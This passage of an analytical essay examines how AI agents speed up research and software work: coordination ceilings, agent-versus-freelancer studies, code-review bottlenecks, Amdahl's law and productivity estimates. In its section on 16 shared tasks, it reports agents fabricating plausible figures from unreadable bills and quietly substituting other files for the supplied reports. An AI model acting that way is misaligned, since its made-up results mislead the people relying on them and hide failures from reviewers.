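3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

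Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, leaves out a quantity that almost nobody has measured.

He identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments such as training runs. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. A laboratory also cannot skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store.

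The other bottleneck is coordinating the agents' thinking. A million automated researchers are useful only if they choose different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

Choosing different plans is difficult for copies of the same model because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of n copies' estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

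n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between copies is 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and adding more can never raise that above ten. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. The formula applies to estimates, such as how well a new training method will work, but not to separate tasks like translating files. The true correlation may also vary widely from one question to another.

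Trammell concedes that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share code and experiment records immediately. Developers may also learn to train copies that think more differently from one another than people do. These advantages could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. A fast-growing population could still reach the new limit, and raising it again would require more research.

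Trammell proposes finding the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the ceiling.

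Trammell's ceiling is hard to locate, since a larger group may slow down simply because it has already found the easy improvements. Comparing 100 agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days could separate the two effects. Both groups would have the same total working time, so if the larger one achieved less, the difficulty of the problem would be an unlikely explanation. Kim and colleagues tested teams of no more than four, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* measured token use instead of progress, so neither study can show where the ceiling is.

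## Agents and people on the same work

An agent can outperform a person by finishing a task sooner, completing more tasks in a week, or producing a better result. Published figures often cover only one of these. For example, an agent that writes a report in ten minutes but invents the numbers may finish sooner than a person, but the report is unusable.

### The same 16 tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave people and agents the same 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance records, writing a report from company filings and designing a landing page. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any software. Four agents attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Programs checked the work at several stages.

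On tasks that both people and agents completed correctly, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

Some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. Another could not extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it searched the web and used different files. If an agent succeeds half as often as a person and every failure is obvious at once, retrying cuts its speed advantage from 8.5 times to about 4 times. When a failure looks like a finished spreadsheet, somebody also has to check the numbers against the bills, and the 88.3% figure does not include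 that time.

The agents were faster partly because they wrote programs for almost every task, even making slides, while people mostly worked in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. Agents averaged 34 actions per run and people 981, although one agent action can write a whole file. A person who writes a script also saves hundreds of clicks, so the agents' lead over freelancers who program is probably smaller.

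About a quarter of the 48 human runs, or 12, involved AI tools, and three quarters of those used AI only for single steps. People who used AI this way worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. People who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the result, but this figure is weak evidence because it comes from about three runs. Wang and colleagues add that people who hand over whole tasks may also know less about those tasks.

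In a further test, a person found the right files for a data-analysis task that Manus had failed. Manus then finished the analysis in 68.7% less time than a person working alone. The agents in this study used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably fail less often.

### Code that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a much larger figure. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

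The score is a ratio of two running times:

speedup = running time of the original code ÷ running time of the improved code

If the original took 520 seconds, Mythos Preview's version would take 10 and the researcher's would take 130. The score does not depend on how long either of them worked: a model that reached 10 seconds would score 52 whether it needed five minutes or two days. Dividing 52 by 4 therefore does not show that Mythos Preview works 13 times as fast as the researcher, who might have gone well beyond 4 with another week. Comparing their speeds would require knowing how long Mythos Preview took to reach a score of 4.

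Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not predict the speedup of real training runs. Still, the rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work, in which every change gets quick, exact feedback.

Another of the company's experiments separates results from working time more clearly. Two researchers and a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by the share of a performance gap they closed, where 0% meant matching the weak supervisor and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing.

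If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents' 800 hours were ten times as many. The agents worked in parallel, so ten of them could have completed those hours in less than four days. They clearly got a better result and may have finished sooner, but they did not save working hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

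In Anthropic's best example of speed, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast, which is close to what Wang and colleagues measured. But Anthropic chose the example, and the human time is an estimate.

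### From pull requests to releases

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

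The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase had nothing to do with any one developer's use of AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. This gave a main estimate of a 1.46-fold increase in output. The gain began with a jump of about 12% and grew as developers used the tools more.

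The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and some other statistical methods gave much lower estimates. The company also suited AI tools unusually well, with no spending limits and a lot of new code. In repositories started before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

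The age of the code may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies. Controlled experiments on isolated tasks found speedups of 21% to 56%, while METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. Under Amdahl's law, the gap between coding and releases would be this large if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before. This calculation is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range. But testing a release and deciding what to include also take time, and faster coding does not give people a reason to download the program.

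### Review as a serial step

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
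| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Review is a serial step for each change, because the reviewer cannot start until the code exists and, under the usual rules, nobody can merge it until the review is over. Adding reviewers raises throughput but does not shorten any single review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, after allowing for author, month and size. This may be partly because the labelled changes were harder.

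Anthropic reports the same bottleneck in its own code review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person together with an AI close without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, so the extra work may depend on the project.

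*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The share was lower for AI-written pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The share fell below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, whose work shows the strongest signs of automation. That group's share was already only about 50% in early 2024, so part of the difference predates the agents.

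A team can drop human review when the faults that get through cost less than the reviews. If the aim is to save time, a review is worth doing when

q × c × D > r

Here q is the chance that a change contains a serious fault, c is the share of such faults that the reviewer catches, D is the time needed to deal with a fault later, and r is the length of the review. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault and a reviewer catches half of them. A ten-minute review then saves time if dealing with a fault later would take more than 200 minutes. Fixing a wrong label in an internal tool takes far less time than that, while dealing with a mistake that charges customers twice takes far more.

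Automated checks make human review less valuable by removing some faults first. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. In the example, removing a third of the faults would raise the break-even time loss from 200 minutes to 300, if the reviewer still caught half of the rest. A thorough test suite can remove many more faults, as it did in the Bun port.

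Skipping human review has not yet done visible harm at the company in He and colleagues' study. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and AI-written code did not lead to an unusual number of quick fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it provides little evidence about faults that appear months later or code that becomes harder to maintain.

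### Amdahl's law and AI research

The same limits matter for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. One detailed forecast, AI 2027, estimates how long people would need for each step without AI or additional computing power, then applies a speedup. It estimates that people would need about 95 years for the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to a system much better than people at every cognitive task. At the 250-fold speedup it gives for such a researcher, that step would take less than five months.

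The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speedups require nearly every part of the work to become faster. AI developers also collect data, design tests, manage training runs and check safety. If AI cannot speed up activities that make up 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times as fast. The essay adds that Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speedups as small as twofold.

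AI 2027 had already argued that AI could speed up research beyond the limit that Amdahl's law seems to set. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all, that limit is a twofold speedup. An AI that chose much better experiments could exceed it, because each experiment would contribute more. The essay accepts that this can happen with two factors but doubts that it works for the many different activities in AI research.

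Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the essay was mistaken about the forecast's milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to outperform people at whatever activity would otherwise hold research back, so by definition no slow 1% would remain. The systems would also run faster than people. If they ran 30 times as fast, even the activities they did no better than people would take a thirtieth of the time, and the ceiling on the speedup would rise from 100 to 3,000.

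The essay's author agreed that the objection rested mainly on this misunderstanding. But a milestone that includes every activity is harder to reach, so the slow activities may delay the milestone instead of limiting what happens afterwards.

Both sides accept that computing power could still be a bottleneck. Greenblatt thinks better judgement and flawless execution could make the same amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He extrapolates from a guess that the best employees of an AI company already use computing power about ten times as well as the median employee. The extrapolation goes far beyond the human range, and no experiment has tested it.

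*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question from the other direction. (R&D is research and development.) It imagines a company with fewer researchers and much less time than a present-day one, but the same total amount of computing. Anyone who expects the slow company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. In one version, each company has 10 million chip-years of computing:

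| Company | H100 chips | Time available to its researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 million | about a week |
| Present-day | 10 million | 1 year |
| Automated | 200,000 | 50 years |

The last row describes a year for researchers who think 50 times as fast. They have 50 years' worth of thinking time, but computers seem to them to run at a fiftieth of their former speed.

In the discussion, one commenter objected that the slow company has an additional handicap. Fifty times as many chips cannot finish a year's training run in a week, because the chips have to exchange data. A fairer comparison would give the slow company 200,000 chips running for 50 years and researchers who were present for only a small part of that time. The commenter still expected the slow company to achieve far less than the automated one. Another objection was that today's methods suit today's balance of researchers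 and chips, so any company whose balance suddenly became very different would do badly at first.

The thought experiment strongly suggests that thinking time has some value, but it cannot show how much a 50-fold increase is worth. Forethought, a research organisation, expects two limits to slow automated AI research. A fixed supply of computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. Forethought still concludes that the first fully automated systems could produce dramatically better ones within months. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research would be a further limit.

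### Staff productivity and the pace of progress

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Yet in April Anthropic said AI's effect on the overall pace of progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling, and in September it still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

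These statements can all be true, because they describe different quantities. Anthropic itself calls the 8-fold figure almost certainly an overstatement of productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, who stresses that some colleagues disagree, tried to work out what it implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that code and other work combine like this:

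output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

If the amount of code rises 8-fold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. Over the range Kwa considers reasonable, the factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91, whether other work can partly replace code or each is of little use without the other.

The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Engineers may also write programs that are fun to make but add little to research. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5.

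The staff poll is harder to interpret. Developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also points out that "4 times as productive" can mean several things:

- The company would do equally well without AI if every employee worked 4 times as fast.
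- The company would do equally well without AI if it had 4 times as many employees.
- This week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI.

The first claim is much stronger than the second, because extra employees cannot shorten steps that must happen in sequence. The third may include work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the figure for Anthropic in the first sense is only about 1.55.

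He then estimates how a gain for staff affects progress:

research speedup = (staff speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing for experiments)^0.45

overall speedup = ⅔ × research speedup + ⅓

The first formula reflects the need for experiments as well as researchers. The second assumes that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If the amount of computing for experiments stays the same, the formulas give:

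| Staff speedup | Research speedup | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simple formula) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (staff poll) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Even a true 4-fold gain for staff would therefore not double the pace of progress, which fits Anthropic's finding. The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement, however. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace would take a 21-fold staff speedup at 0.3 and a 3.7-fold speedup at 0.7. Anthropic had suggested that a doubling would take about ten times the gain it observed, or roughly 40-fold. That is hard to reconcile with the formulas, because a 40-fold staff speedup would more than double the pace even at 0.3. The 4-fold poll result may not measure staff speed in the sense the formulas require.

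Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI assistance. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. With an exponent of 0.45, this alone would raise research input about 1.6-fold each year. Anthropic therefore has to separate that growth from the effect of its agents.

### The 60-minute job with failures and review

In the earlier example, a job took a person 60 minutes and an agent 7.1, of which 1.1 went on thinking and typing and 6 on waiting for programs. Suppose now that the agent succeeds 80% of the time and that a colleague needs ten minutes to review each attempt. If the review catches every failure and the agent then starts again, the average time to a correct result is

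(1.1 + 6 + 10) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 21 minutes

The agent's speed advantage falls from 8.5 times to 2.8 times. This comparison slightly understates the advantage, because a person's work usually gets a review too. If the person succeeds at the first attempt and the review takes ten minutes, the total is 70 minutes, and the agent is 3.3 times as fast.

The next table starts from that 3.3 and improves one input at a time. Faster programs and shorter reviews help the person as well.

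| Input | Agent's advantage if halved | Agent's advantage if reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's thinking and typing time | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Failure rate | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Waiting for programs | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Review time | 4.3 | 6.8 |

Review matters most here because it is the longest part of each attempt. An infinitely fast model would only raise the agent's speed advantage over the person from 3.3 times to 3.5 times. If each test run took an hour, faster programs would matter more than faster reviews. A low success rate would matter more than any of these factors. At 50% success the agent is only twice as fast as the person, and below about 24% it is slower.

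The calculation also assumes that a reviewer is available immediately. If every attempt waits an hour for review, the person needs 130 minutes and the agent 96, so the agent's speed advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.35. This could realistically happen when agents produce changes faster than a company can add reviewers.

With enough agents running at once, a reviewer always has something to review and spends an average of 12.5 minutes on each correct result, including time spent on failed attempts. Without agents, the same result takes 70 minutes of human work. The company therefore gets 5.6 times as much finished work from each hour of its employees' time, although any single job is only 3.3 times as fast. Adding agents or speeding up the model cannot increase the 5.6-fold gain, but cutting each review to five minutes would raise it to more than 10.
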